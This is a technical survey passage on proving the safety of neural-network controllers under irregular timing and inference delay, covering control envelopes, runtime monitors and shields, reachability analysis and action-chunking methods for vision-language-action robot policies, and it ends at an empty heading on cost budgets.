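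The proof is by induction. Suppose the car's position p is positive at the start of a round, and the controller picks a velocity v for which p + Tv is also positive. After s seconds the car is at p + sv. Since the velocity is constant during the round, this position lies between p and p + Tv for every s from 0 to T, so it is positive. The next round then starts from a positive position, and the same argument applies.

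The proof allows s to vary from round to round. With T = 300 ms, it covers a controller that decides after 20 ms, then 290 ms, then 150 ms. Schwarzmann and Lunze's diverging loop shows that checking a few fixed rates would not be enough.

The limit on t is an assumption, like an invariant in a timed automaton. If the real controller ever takes longer than T, the proof no longer applies. The model can't get stuck the way a model with a timelock can, because v = 0 is always available.

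The control step permits many velocities, and researchers call such a set of permitted choices a control envelope. A proof about the envelope covers any controller, including a neural network, that stays inside it.

### The condition for following another car

Prebet and colleagues applied this pattern to a public case study on highway driving. A neural network drives one car in a single lane, with another car ahead or behind. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, while the network's car observes and decides at least once every T seconds. The proofs use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic.

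Take the case in which the network's car is behind. It travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. The front car can brake with a deceleration of up to B, and the network's car can always brake with at least b. Before the car adopts an acceleration a (negative for braking), the free gap between the cars must satisfy one of three conditions:

- If the car brakes with b or more, the gap must exceed v²/(2b) − u²/(2B). The calculation uses b even if the car is braking harder at the moment, because only b is certain.
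- If the car brakes more gently than b but will still stop within T seconds, the gap must exceed v²/(2|a|) − u²/(2B).
- Otherwise the car must be able to start braking at its next decision, up to T seconds later. The gap must then exceed v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) + C.

C is the correction distance:

C = (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

The second bracket is the distance the car covers before its next decision. The factor 1 + a/b accounts for the change in braking distance as the car speeds up or slows down during that time.

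The table uses the invented values from the earlier following-distance example, where both cars travel at 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The two values of T are the decision gaps of the small controller and the neural policy in the running example.

| Action | C for T = 20 ms | C for T = 300 ms | Gap needed for T = 20 ms | Gap needed for T = 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | none | none | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
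| Idle (a = 0) | 0.4 m | 6.0 m | 25.4 m | 31.0 m |
| Accelerate (a = 2 m/s²) | 0.6 m | 9.1 m | 25.6 m | 34.1 m |

For full acceleration, the result equals the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with T as the response time. The new condition is less strict for other actions because it accounts for what the car is about to do. A controller with the longer decision gap has to stop accelerating 8.5 m earlier.

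The proof covers irregular timing by replacing T in the condition with the time remaining until the next forced decision. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the follower car in about 15 seconds. That proof holds for trips of any length and for all parameter values within their stated ranges.

### From the condition to the network

The theorem is about the envelope, so engineers still have to show that the network stays inside it. The ModelPlex technique turns the envelope into a formula that compares the values before and after a decision. For the simple car, the formula requires the decision to leave p unchanged, reset the clock and set a new velocity v⁺ such that p + Tv⁺ > 0.

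A monitor checks each action the network chooses and substitutes a fallback action, here braking, if the check fails. A shield checks all available actions and picks the one the network rates highest among those that pass. Neither needs any knowledge of the network's internals.

A program can also check the network against the formula before the car drives. It searches the states the proof allows for one in which the network would choose a forbidden action. For the simple car and a network f, it has to show that p > 0 implies p + T·f(p) > 0. If the search finds no forbidden action, the network needs no monitor.

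The highway network scores three actions (brake, idle and accelerate) and takes the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues trained two such networks and searched both with NCubeV, a tool that lists every region of inputs that leads to a forbidden action. They then simulated one representative case from each region twice, first with the simulator's ordinary front car and then with one that makes an emergency stop.

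| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes with the ordinary front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes with the braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

A forbidden action doesn't always end in a crash, because the condition covers the worst the front car could do. But braking would have avoided all 538 crashes that the first network had with the ordinary front car.

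In a separate test of 1,000 runs, each starting from a state where a crash was avoidable, the front car braked hard and the network's car had only its guaranteed braking power. The first network crashed in 99.6% of the runs on its own and in none with either the monitor or the shield. It had learned in a simulator where front cars rarely brake hard and its own brakes always work at full strength, so training did little to make it keep a larger distance.

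For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made sudden stops common during training. It then completed 1,000 random simulated runs with a braking front car without crashing, but the search still found thousands of starting points from which it crashed.

### When "brake" makes the car speed up

The networks supplied with the case study could not be checked in this way because their actions had different effects from those in the written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" changes the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. The fallback on which the whole proof relies could therefore have shortened the gap, so Prebet and colleagues trained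 new networks whose actions set the acceleration directly.

A second mismatch came from how the simulator handled time. In 181 of the second network's cases with the ordinary front car, and in 40 with the braking one, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop instead of following the network. The proof rules out such crashes. They were caused by the Euler method, which advances the simulation in short steps and treats the rates of change as constant within each step. The simplest form of the method gives a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² a stopping distance of 41 m with ten steps per second and 40.1 m with a hundred, while the correct distance is 40 m. With shorter steps, the false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

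### What the clock leaves out

In this model, as in the idealised timed automata, the controller can read p and set v at the same instant. T therefore limits the time between decisions but not the age of the observations they use, so a policy can keep to T and still break the rule by acting on old observations.

Suppose T is 300 ms and the simple car is approaching zero at 3 m/s. The controller observes p = 1 m and keeps this velocity, which the condition permits because the car would be at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 m after 300 ms. If the computation takes 100 ms, the car is already at 0.7 m when the new command takes effect. Over the next 300 ms, the command moves the car another 0.9 m, to −0.2 m.

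The repair is to include the old command in the condition. With inference time δ, the old velocity applies for δ seconds after the observation and the new one for up to T seconds after that, so the controller needs

p + δ·v_old + T·v_new > 0

The induction works as before. The previous decision guarantees that p + δ·v_old is positive, so v_new = 0 is always permitted. But the model needs an extra variable for the command still in force. If the network does not receive that command as an input, verification must succeed for every old command that could be in force in a given state.

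In the highway example, the same repair means predicting the car's position and speed when the new command takes effect, then applying the three conditions to that predicted state. Suppose δ is 100 ms, T is 300 ms, and the car is still accelerating at 2 m/s² under its old command. The necessary gaps rise to 28.0 m for braking, 34.1 m for idling and 37.2 m for accelerating. The last is the same gap found earlier for a reaction time of 400 ms.

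Simply replacing T with 400 ms in the condition gives 33.0 m for idling. This is 1.1 m too little because it ignores the 100 ms in which the car continues to accelerate.

The condition needs no such prediction for the front car, because the nearest point at which that car could stop, its position plus u²/(2B), never moves backwards, whatever the car does. An old observation of the front car therefore makes the condition more cautious but not wrong.

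If the inference time varies, the new command may take effect at any point between the shortest and longest inference times. For the simple car, the final position depends linearly on when the command switches, so checking those two times is enough. Varying inference time can also make the gap between two commands longer than the gap between two observations. With observations every 300 ms and inference times from 80 to 100 ms, consecutive commands can be up to 320 ms apart.

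Another option is to treat the age of an observation as a measurement error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the same kind of proof to bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. They wanted to cover rounding errors on real hardware, but the proof holds whatever the source of the error. In one example, a robot approaches a wall at no more than 10 m/s and decides at least once per second. They proved its controller safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the velocity. If the units are metres and seconds, a position that is 25 ms old is wrong by at most 0.25 m, so the proof would cover that delay. This method needs no record of the old command, but it must assume the top speed in the worst direction, so it usually requires larger margins.

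Some envelopes tolerate no error at all. Like De Wulf's controller that was safe only for Δ = 0, they have correct proofs but cannot be used on a real machine. Teuber and colleagues show that a robot that can only stand still or move towards the wall may end up right next to it, where the smallest error in velocity causes a collision. Allowing the robot to reverse solves the problem. They also had to revise an earlier envelope for adaptive cruise control because it relied on the brakes delivering exactly their maximum deceleration.

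In the same work, Teuber and colleagues give a rare example of a neural controller whose inference time is known exactly. They compiled their networks for a programmable chip, on which each computation takes a fixed number of clock cycles, between 567 and 656 depending on the network. At 100 MHz, 656 cycles would take 6.6 microseconds. The cruise-control network has only 256 neurons and about 12,000 parameters, so we can infer little from these timings about robot policies with billions of parameters.

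### Why more frequent control is harder to verify

Reachability analysis is more automatic than differential dynamic logic, which requires a person to find the envelope and the invariant. A tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give for any of them, and calculates where the machine could be one control step later. It then repeats this from the new set. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the exact set is generally too hard to compute, so the tools calculate a larger one that certainly contains it. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the machine is safe for the period analysed.

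Most of these methods assume a fixed control period. Raising the control frequency usually improves control, but with these methods it also makes safety harder to prove, because there are more steps and each one enlarges the set a little. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) examines this effect closely.

For example, suppose a tool divides the state space into cells and rounds each result outwards to whole cells. A vehicle moves at 1 m/s, and the cells are 10 cm wide. With one step per second, the vehicle moves exactly ten cells per step. With a hundred steps per second, it moves 1 cm per step, so after each step it may be in the same cell or the next one. After one second, or a hundred steps, the tool can show only that the vehicle has moved between 0 and 10 m.

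ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and steers by camera images. They divided its possible sideways positions and headings into 16,384 cells and counted the cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

| Control frequency | Share of cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
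| Continuous, with wider error bounds | 83% |

The last two rows come from the new method, which assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously. For each cell, it replaces the network with a linear formula plus an error range. The aircraft's motion under this formula is an ordinary system of differential equations, so existing tools can compute the motion over a whole time step before rounding to cells. The formula must be valid wherever the aircraft might go during the step, so the method enlarges the region around the cell until it contains the entire calculated motion.

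The 83% figure is not yet fully proved. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated the error ranges from samples, then used two network verifiers to check them. For about 80% of the cells the verifiers returned no result, in many cases even after 12 hours. They confirmed most of the remaining ranges but found a few that the network exceeded by about 5%, so the researchers widened all the ranges by 10%.

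Controllers that act at high frequency were still hard to verify in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verification tools on 12 neural control problems. In a cruise-control problem, the network acts every 100 ms for 5 seconds, or 50 steps, and all four tools verified it within about three seconds. In CartPole, a network balances a pole on a moving cart for 10 seconds. The report gives its "latency" as 20 ms, which appears to mean the control step, so the tools have to analyze 500 steps. Only one tool succeeded, and only after its developers had shrunk the range of starting states to 40% of its original size in each dimension. None of the networks tested has more than about a thousand neurons.

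### Does a proof for continuous control cover a sampled controller?

A safety proof for continuous control may not cover a controller that acts at intervals, even very short ones, and a controller proved safe at 20 Hz may be unsafe with continuous updates. Sasaki and colleagues report an example of the second case. A network controls a pendulum that starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, and the angle must be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. Three tools verified the network with each command held for 50 ms. A fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, and it found a starting state from which the same network brings the pendulum into the permitted range too late.

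*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also does not assume a fixed period. It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must decrease everywhere in the region under study. For continuous control, the verifier must bound the function's rate of change, which involves derivatives that earlier network verifiers did not support. An extended verifier can do this, but the strictest form of the check is hard to scale to systems with many variables.

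*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) allows irregular intervals. In one of its two designs, a trigger sends the current state to the network only if it differs too much from the last one sent. In the other, the controller calculates the next update time in advance. The machine holds the last command between updates. Ma and colleagues prove that the system settles at its target from a certain region of starting states, and they choose the trigger's settings to make this region large. The proof covers the intervals the trigger produces, not arbitrary ones below a limit T. It also assumes that each new command takes effect in the same step as the measurement, so it leaves out inference time.

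ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real systems run neither at a perfectly fixed frequency nor continuously, and they leave variable frequencies to future work. The loop with a clock is therefore the better starting point for a policy with irregular timing, if someone can find an envelope.

### Certificates that hold for any delay

A different approach is to prove that the delay doesn't matter. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, give conditions under which a system with a neural controller returns to its resting state whatever the delay. The conditions are demanding:

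- Apart from the network, the system is linear.
- It is a positive system, meaning that its variables never fall below zero if they start at or above it. Fluid levels in connected tanks behave like this. The system must remain positive with the network and the delay included.
- Over a certain range of inputs, the network's output stays between two fixed multiples of its input.
- The system would be stable without any delay if the network always gave the upper of these two values.
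- The delays are constant.

Montazeri and Siami's example has three variables and is unstable without the network. If all three start with the same value and history, they stay equal and can be treated as one variable, x. Without the network, x changes at the rate −5x(t) + 9x(t − τ), where τ is the delay, and it grows because the delayed term has the larger coefficient. The network subtracts between 7.32 and 9 times x(t − τ), leaving a delayed term of between 0 and 1.68 times x(t − τ). Because 1.68 is less than 5, x then decays at any delay. Montazeri and Siami simulated the full system with delays from 0.2 to 16 seconds, and the results agreed with the theorem.

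The second condition excludes most robot arms. In the earlier example, where a delay makes an arm overshoot its target, the rate of change is −5x(t − τ), and this negative delayed term can push x below zero. In Montazeri and Siami's example, the network may cancel the delayed influence but not reverse it.

The theorem requires a constant delay, but the delay varies when a controller acts at intervals. While the machine holds a command, the observation that command was based on ages from δ, when the command takes effect, to δ + T, just before the next command replaces it. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover sample-and-hold control.

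When the certificate applies, it guarantees only that the system eventually settles. In the simplified example with the largest remaining delayed term, the deviation eventually halves about every 0.3 seconds if the delay is 0.2 seconds, but only about every 10 seconds if the delay is 16 seconds, so a rule with a time limit also needs an upper bound on the delay.

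## What does inference delay do to a policy that plans several actions ahead?

The proofs in the previous section cover small networks that choose one command at a time. Most vision-language-action models output action chunks instead. For these models, inference delay affects both how soon the arm reacts and how well each new chunk fits the motion already under way.

### How a policy produces a chunk

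A typical vision-language-action model has a large part that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller part that generates the actions. The smaller part starts with random numbers for the whole chunk of actions and refines them, often in five to ten steps, until they form a movement like those in the training data. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, can produce 50 actions at a time, one for each 20 ms control step, so each plan covers one second. With an execution horizon s of 25, the arm follows the first half of the plan and then switches to a new one.

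According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), carrying out more actions per chunk (a larger s) makes the motion smoother and requires fewer calls to the policy, but the robot responds later to changes around it. Short horizons are risky because consecutive chunks can follow different plans. In an example from Black and colleagues, one chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the next takes it below. Switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

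### How long does one call take?

The measurements in the table come from *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026), and three papers that present new models or systems: *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) and *From Pixels to Actions* (2026).

| Model | Graphics processor | Time per call | Source |
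|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, one camera image, optimised | H100 (data centre) | 23 ms | Tang and colleagues |
| π0.5, one camera image, optimised | RTX 4090 (consumer) | 32 ms | Tang and colleagues |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, 4.7 billion parameters | RTX 4090 | 80 ms | *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* |
| DASH models in four sizes, run synchronously | RTX 4090 | 103 to 243 ms | *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* |
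| Model with 30-action chunks | RTX 3090 (older consumer) | 283 ms | *From Pixels to Actions* |
| SmolVLA, a small open model | RTX 3090 | 405 ms | Agouzoul |

Software affects inference time as much as hardware does, so a measured time applies to one installation and not to a model in general. The model with 30-action chunks takes 283 ms when compiled for the processor and 515 ms otherwise. In *vla.cpp*, the round trip for a single robot arm took between 111 ms and 3.65 seconds, depending on the software backend. Published times for the same model also differ widely. For SmolVLA, *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 206 ms, while *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 ms.

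The refinement steps often take most of the inference time. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) found that generating the actions took 65 to 75% of the call time in three of the four models it examined before compilation. In *From Pixels to Actions*, cutting the steps from ten to two roughly halves the call time, to 148 ms.

### Waiting for the policy or moving on

In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its current chunk of actions, takes a new observation and holds its position until the policy has computed the next chunk. In asynchronous execution, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

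Suppose the arm carries out ten actions per chunk at 20 Hz, which takes 500 ms, and one inference call takes 343 ms, an illustrative value within the range in the table. In the worst case, a person enters just after the camera has taken a picture.

| Time after entry | Synchronous execution | Asynchronous execution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The policy starts to compute and the arm holds still | The policy starts to compute and the arm follows the previous chunk |
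| 343 ms | The arm starts ten actions planned without the person | The arm switches to a chunk planned without the person |
| 500 ms | The arm is still moving | The camera takes the first picture that shows the person |
| 843 ms | The camera takes the first picture that shows the person, and the arm holds still | The first action that takes account of the person begins |
| 1,186 ms | The first action that takes account of the person begins | |

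Lu and colleagues give the general formulas, which again add δ to the decision gap. A robot that waits has a decision gap of sΔt + δ, because each cycle contains both the actions and the computation. A robot that moves on has a decision gap of sΔt. The longest reaction times are therefore

- sΔt + 2δ in synchronous execution, here 500 + 686 = 1,186 ms, and
- sΔt + δ in asynchronous execution, here 500 + 343 = 843 ms.

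Both are far above the 300 ms the arm has to stop, even before adding braking time. A shorter execution horizon helps, but not enough. The arm has to carry out at least seven actions per chunk to avoid running out of commands during the next call, and its longest reaction time is then still 693 ms. Even when a person enters just before the camera takes a picture, the arm doesn't respond for 343 ms.

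Asynchronous execution has less of an advantage for an emergency stop than the formulas suggest, because a robot stands still while it waits for inference. In the table, both arms make their last uninformed movement 843 ms after the entry. If people enter at random moments, the last such movement ends after 422 ms on average for the waiting arm and 593 ms for the asynchronous arm. These figures leave out braking, and the pauses are not a reliable safeguard, because the waiting arm can start moving again after a person has entered.

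### Smooth motion and fast reaction are different goals

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but it doesn't necessarily base actions on newer observations. Wen and colleagues calculate the average age of the observation behind each action. If the robot requests each chunk just in time, this age is the same as in synchronous execution, 575 ms in the example. Requesting chunks as often as possible lowers it to 500 ms. According to Lu and colleagues, asynchronous execution shortens the average reaction time by only half the inference time.

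Carrying out fewer actions per chunk shortens reaction time much more. Tang and colleagues report that their method cuts the longest reaction time of π0.5 on an H100 from 546 to 46 ms. The 546 ms figure is for a robot that waits for each inference call to finish and then spends 500 ms carrying out 25 actions. Asynchronous execution with the same 25 actions would save only 23 ms. The other 477 ms of the reduction come from starting each call as soon as the previous one ends, so that the robot carries out fewer actions from each chunk.

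Frequent calls mean frequent switches between chunks, and each switch may cause a jerk. Much of the work on asynchronous execution therefore focuses on smoothing these switches. Lu and colleagues instead produce the first action sooner. They found that early actions in a chunk need less refinement than later ones, so their method finishes the first action in one step instead of ten and sends it to the robot while it refines the rest.

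*React When You Need To* (2026) points out that existing methods call the policy continuously or at a preset rate, regardless of what happens in the scene, and proposes having events trigger the calls instead. A reaction-time bound for such a system would also have to include the time the trigger takes to detect the event.

### Why the policy acts on the wrong state

Reinforcement learning usually describes control as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A delay breaks this assumption because the right action then depends on the actions still waiting to be carried out as well as on the latest observation. Suppose a gripper must stop at 10 cm, can move 2 cm forward or back in each step, and carries out every action three steps after the policy chooses it. The latest observation shows the gripper at 6 cm. If three forward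 moves are already in the queue, the gripper will be at 12 cm when the new action takes effect, so the policy should move it back. If the queue holds three "stay" actions instead, the gripper will still be at 6 cm and the policy should move it forward.

The standard solution for a constant delay is to extend the state with the pending actions. The policy then chooses its action from "6 cm, with three forward moves pending", which determines where the gripper will be. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits this result to Bertsekas (1987) for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain (1992) for delayed observations. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that a policy acting without delay in the extended process receives the same rewards, with the same probabilities, as it would in the original process with the delay. *Delayed Reinforcement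 Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains that a constant delay has the same effect whether the observation or the action is late.

Under the definition in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), each step of delay multiplies the number of extended states by the number of possible actions. With the gripper's three actions, a three-step delay gives 27 times as many states, and a 16-step delay gives 43 million times as many. Extending the state also doesn't make the controller react sooner. The queue shows where the gripper will be, but it contains no information about a person who entered after the last observation.

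Most vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations that pair each picture with the actions that immediately follow it. They have no input for queued actions, so under delay they plan from a position that the arm has already left. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on π0.5 in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which little moves except the robot. With a delay of five control steps, the model succeeded 46.9% of the time when it ran each new chunk from its first action. Skipping the five actions whose time had passed raised this to 89.5%. When the simulator supplied the picture and robot state from the moment of execution, the success rate was 96.6% at every delay up to 20 steps, so outdated inputs caused almost all the loss of success in these tasks.

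### Freezing the actions that will run anyway

Real-time chunking, a method from Black and colleagues, makes each new chunk of actions continue the old one, for example when the robot has carried out 25 of the old chunk's 50 actions.

1. The robot sends its latest observation to the policy and continues with the old chunk.
2. The program estimates the delay as the longest one it has recently recorded, for example six control steps.
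3. The robot will carry out the next six old actions during the computation anyway, so the program freezes them as the first six actions of the new chunk.
4. The following 19 actions also overlap with the old chunk. The program pulls them towards their old values, strongly at first and then less and less.
5. The last 25 actions lie beyond the old chunk, so the policy generates them freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the action that matches the elapsed time.

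After each refinement step, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old actions and corrects the next step to reduce the difference. This requires no retraining, but in the robot experiments the corrections increased the time for a call to π0.5 from 76 ms to 97 ms.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with two-armed robots, such as lighting a candle with a match, in 480 trials. They added delays of 100 and 200 ms to imitate larger models or distant servers. Real-time chunking kept the same average throughput, which combines success and speed, while synchronous execution became steadily slower. At both added delays, a method that averages overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's protective stop switched them off.

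The corrections can also lengthen the delay. *Same Path, Less Time* found that calls to π0.5 took 1.79 times as long, which increased the inference delay from three control steps to six.

### Training with simulated delay

A policy can also learn to continue an existing plan. Agouzoul describes training-time real-time chunking, a later method from Black and other researchers. For each training example, the program picks a random delay d, gives the policy the first d correct actions and scores only the actions after them. On the robot, the queued actions take the place of the correct ones. The policy receives the queue as an input, as it should according to the theory, and needs no corrections during refinement. Agouzoul measured 403 ms per call, compared with 405 ms for the unmodified policy.

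In deployment, a policy receives actions from its own earlier chunks, which contain mistakes. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gradually replace the correct actions in training with the original policy's predictions. The new policy learns small corrections to the original and can handle different delays without separate training for each.

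Policies that receive the queued actions can learn to copy them and ignore the images, because successive actions are usually similar and copying is often nearly right. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, this makes a policy less reactive. In its design, the policy can use the queued actions only when predicting the first few new ones, and must predict later actions from the images, the instruction and the robot's state.

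In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, asynchronous execution without delay training succeeded slightly less often than synchronous execution on 50 simulated tasks. Training on inputs as outdated as those in deployment raised the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

### Predicting where the robot will be

VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, uses the queue to calculate the robot's future position. If the arm is at 6 cm and will move another 6 cm during the computation, the policy receives 12 cm as the arm's position, together with the current picture. They found that existing models make too little use of the position input, so they retrain the models. In training, they combine the same picture with positions from several later moments, so the policy can only get the examples right by using the position. Each position is paired with the actions that follow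 it.

On Kinetix, a simulator with tasks such as throwing and catching, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs at a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2% for unrepaired asynchronous execution. A real robot playing table tennis returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH, and none with synchronous execution, unrepaired asynchronous execution or real-time chunking.

The camera images the policy plans from are still out of date, however. FutureRTC, from Jiang and colleagues, predicts what the cameras will show when the new chunk of actions begins, working on the policy's internal image features rather than pixels.

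1. A small network corrects the calculated future position, because real arms don't follow commands exactly.
2. A second network uses the queued actions to estimate where each part of the image will move, and shifts the features accordingly.
3. The same network fills in areas that the arm will uncover.
4. The unchanged policy receives the predicted features and position and plans from them.

All this adds less than 4 ms to a call to π0.5. The table gives the success rates Jiang and colleagues measured for π0.5 on LIBERO. Without delay, the policy's success rate was 96.6%.

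| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous execution without repair | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.9% | 83.2% | 77.5% | 73.7% |
| Training-time real-time chunking | 89.4% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| VLASH | 88.0% | 83.4% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| FutureRTC | 94.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 88.5% |

These tasks suit FutureRTC because nearly all changes in the image come from the robot's own movement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle when other agents move independently. For example, when a person steps into the workspace, a prediction made from the queued actions cannot show them because they were not in the earlier image.

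### Which repair works best?

Agouzoul published an independent comparison in May 2026. It covers both forms of real-time chunking, VLASH and a method called A2C2, in which a small extra network adjusts every action using the latest observation. On Kinetix, A2C2 solved over 90% of the tasks at delays of up to eight steps, while unrepaired execution fell below 40%. The results for SmolVLA on LIBERO, read from a graph, are approximate:

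| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous execution without repair | 61% | 10 to 12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time real-time chunking (trained up to 8 steps) | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH (trained up to 16 steps) | 57 to 61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH result is an upper bound because the test supplied the robot's true future position, which a real robot would have to estimate. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Training-time real-time chunking was nearly unaffected by delay on Kinetix but lost more than half of its success rate on LIBERO.

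Absolute numbers from different studies are hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues report 56.2% for unrepaired SmolVLA at 20 steps, about five times Agouzoul's figure. One difference is that their robot carried out 25 actions per chunk, while Agouzoul's carried out 50.

A2C2's small network takes about 7 ms and can use a new picture at every control step, so it could in principle respond to a person long before the next chunk. But it learned to make small corrections to a plan, and Agouzoul's tests don't show whether it would command an emergency stop.

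### When the delay differs from its estimate

Agouzoul kept the delay fixed in each test and notes that real delays vary. *World Action Models in Real Time* (Cai, Liu and Rong, August 2026) examines this problem on a real robot, using a model that predicts video together with actions and takes most of a second from camera to command. It reports that the true delay fluctuates around its estimate with network traffic, processor load and command queue length.

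If a chunk arrives earlier than expected, the robot switches slightly too soon, which usually does little harm. But if it arrives late, the robot has already moved past the point where the chunk was supposed to take over. At 0.3 m/s and ten commands per second, a chunk one control step late begins 3 cm behind the arm, so the arm jumps back. According to Cai, Liu and Rong, no method of blending the chunks can repair this jump.

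They set the estimate to the median delay, eight control steps, so up to half of the calls could take longer. Real-time chunking uses the longest recent delay, which is a more cautious estimate, but the next call can still exceed it. Kim and colleagues hold back early results until a fixed time, which removes the variation in delay only among calls that finish by then.

Cai, Liu and Rong compared six strategies on three tasks, with five trials for each combination. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for four of the strategies.

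| Strategy | Picking from a conveyor | Block into slot | Food into microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Asynchronous without repair | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Blending old and new actions during refinement | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Training-time real-time chunking | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Waiting was slow but worked well when only the robot moved, and it failed on the conveyor, where objects kept moving during each call. Blending gave smooth motion but was too imprecise for the slot. The original form of real-time chunking scored only 30 on the conveyor, because its corrections did not hold the frozen actions closely enough on this robot and made the delay longer. This contradicts the strong results of Black and colleagues, but five trials per task are too few to resolve the disagreement.

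Cai, Liu and Rong also consider an obstacle that appears suddenly. The new chunk should then differ sharply from the old one, but most of the repairs pull it back towards the old plan, and none of the six strategies can handle this case. In the 50-action example of real-time chunking, the pull lasts for 19 actions after the switch, or 380 ms at 50 Hz, which is longer than the time allowed for the arm's emergency stop.

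### Has anyone tested a safety deadline?

These studies measure task success, completion time and smoothness. None of them tests a time-bounded safety rule, such as stopping within 300 ms of a person entering. Table tennis comes closest, since the ball sets a deadline for every stroke. But the hit rate doesn't distinguish misses caused by late actions from those caused by wrong ones.

Tang and colleagues calculate their longest reaction time from measured inference times, not worst-case execution times. Even if every call took exactly the 23.2 ms they measured on the H100, the arm would miss the running example's limit by 12 ms. It needs 200 ms to brake, which leaves 100 ms. Two calls take 46 ms, and the camera and motor delays that Wu and colleagues measured on their robot add 66 ms, for a total of 112 ms. A safety filter that can stop the arm without waiting for the policy would save the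 46 ms, but it needs time for its own computation and depends on sensor data that may also arrive late.

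## What changes when a policy runs at another frequency or holds its actions longer?

Timing can go wrong even if a policy computes instantly. If an engineer trains a policy at 20 Hz and runs it on an arm that takes commands at 50 Hz, no command is late, but the arm may move too fast and its safety rules may change meaning. This is because reinforcement learning measures many quantities in steps instead of seconds.

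### Numbers that depend on the step

| Setting | At 20 Hz | At 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop within 6 steps" | 300 ms | 120 ms |
| Move 10 mm per step | 200 mm/s | 500 mm/s |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | Looks about 5 s ahead | Looks about 2 s ahead |

The arm in the running example needs 200 ms to brake, so it can't satisfy the stopping rule at 50 Hz, where six steps last only 120 ms. At 10 Hz, the same six steps would allow 600 ms, twice the intended limit. The change in speed is also dangerous because, with the same brakes, an arm moving 2.5 times as fast needs 6.25 times the distance to stop.

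With a discount factor γ, a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, and as a rule of thumb the agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 Hz. Keeping the five-second horizon at 50 Hz requires a γ of 0.99^(20/50), or about 0.996. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) starts from a horizon in physical time, T_h, and sets 1/(1 − γ) = T_h/Δt, which also gives 0.996 for five seconds and a 20 ms step. Learning becomes harder when the horizon spans more steps, because more actions share the credit for each outcome.

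Rewards also need rescaling when the step length changes. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, multiply each step's reward by the length of the step. Suppose an arm gets 1 point per step for useful movement and loses 100 points if it hits someone. At 20 Hz, the collision penalty equals five seconds of movement reward. At 50 Hz it equals only two seconds, so the agent has less reason to avoid a collision. The engineer should therefore scale the movement reward by step length and keep the one-off penalty unchanged.

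### What a cost budget permits per hour

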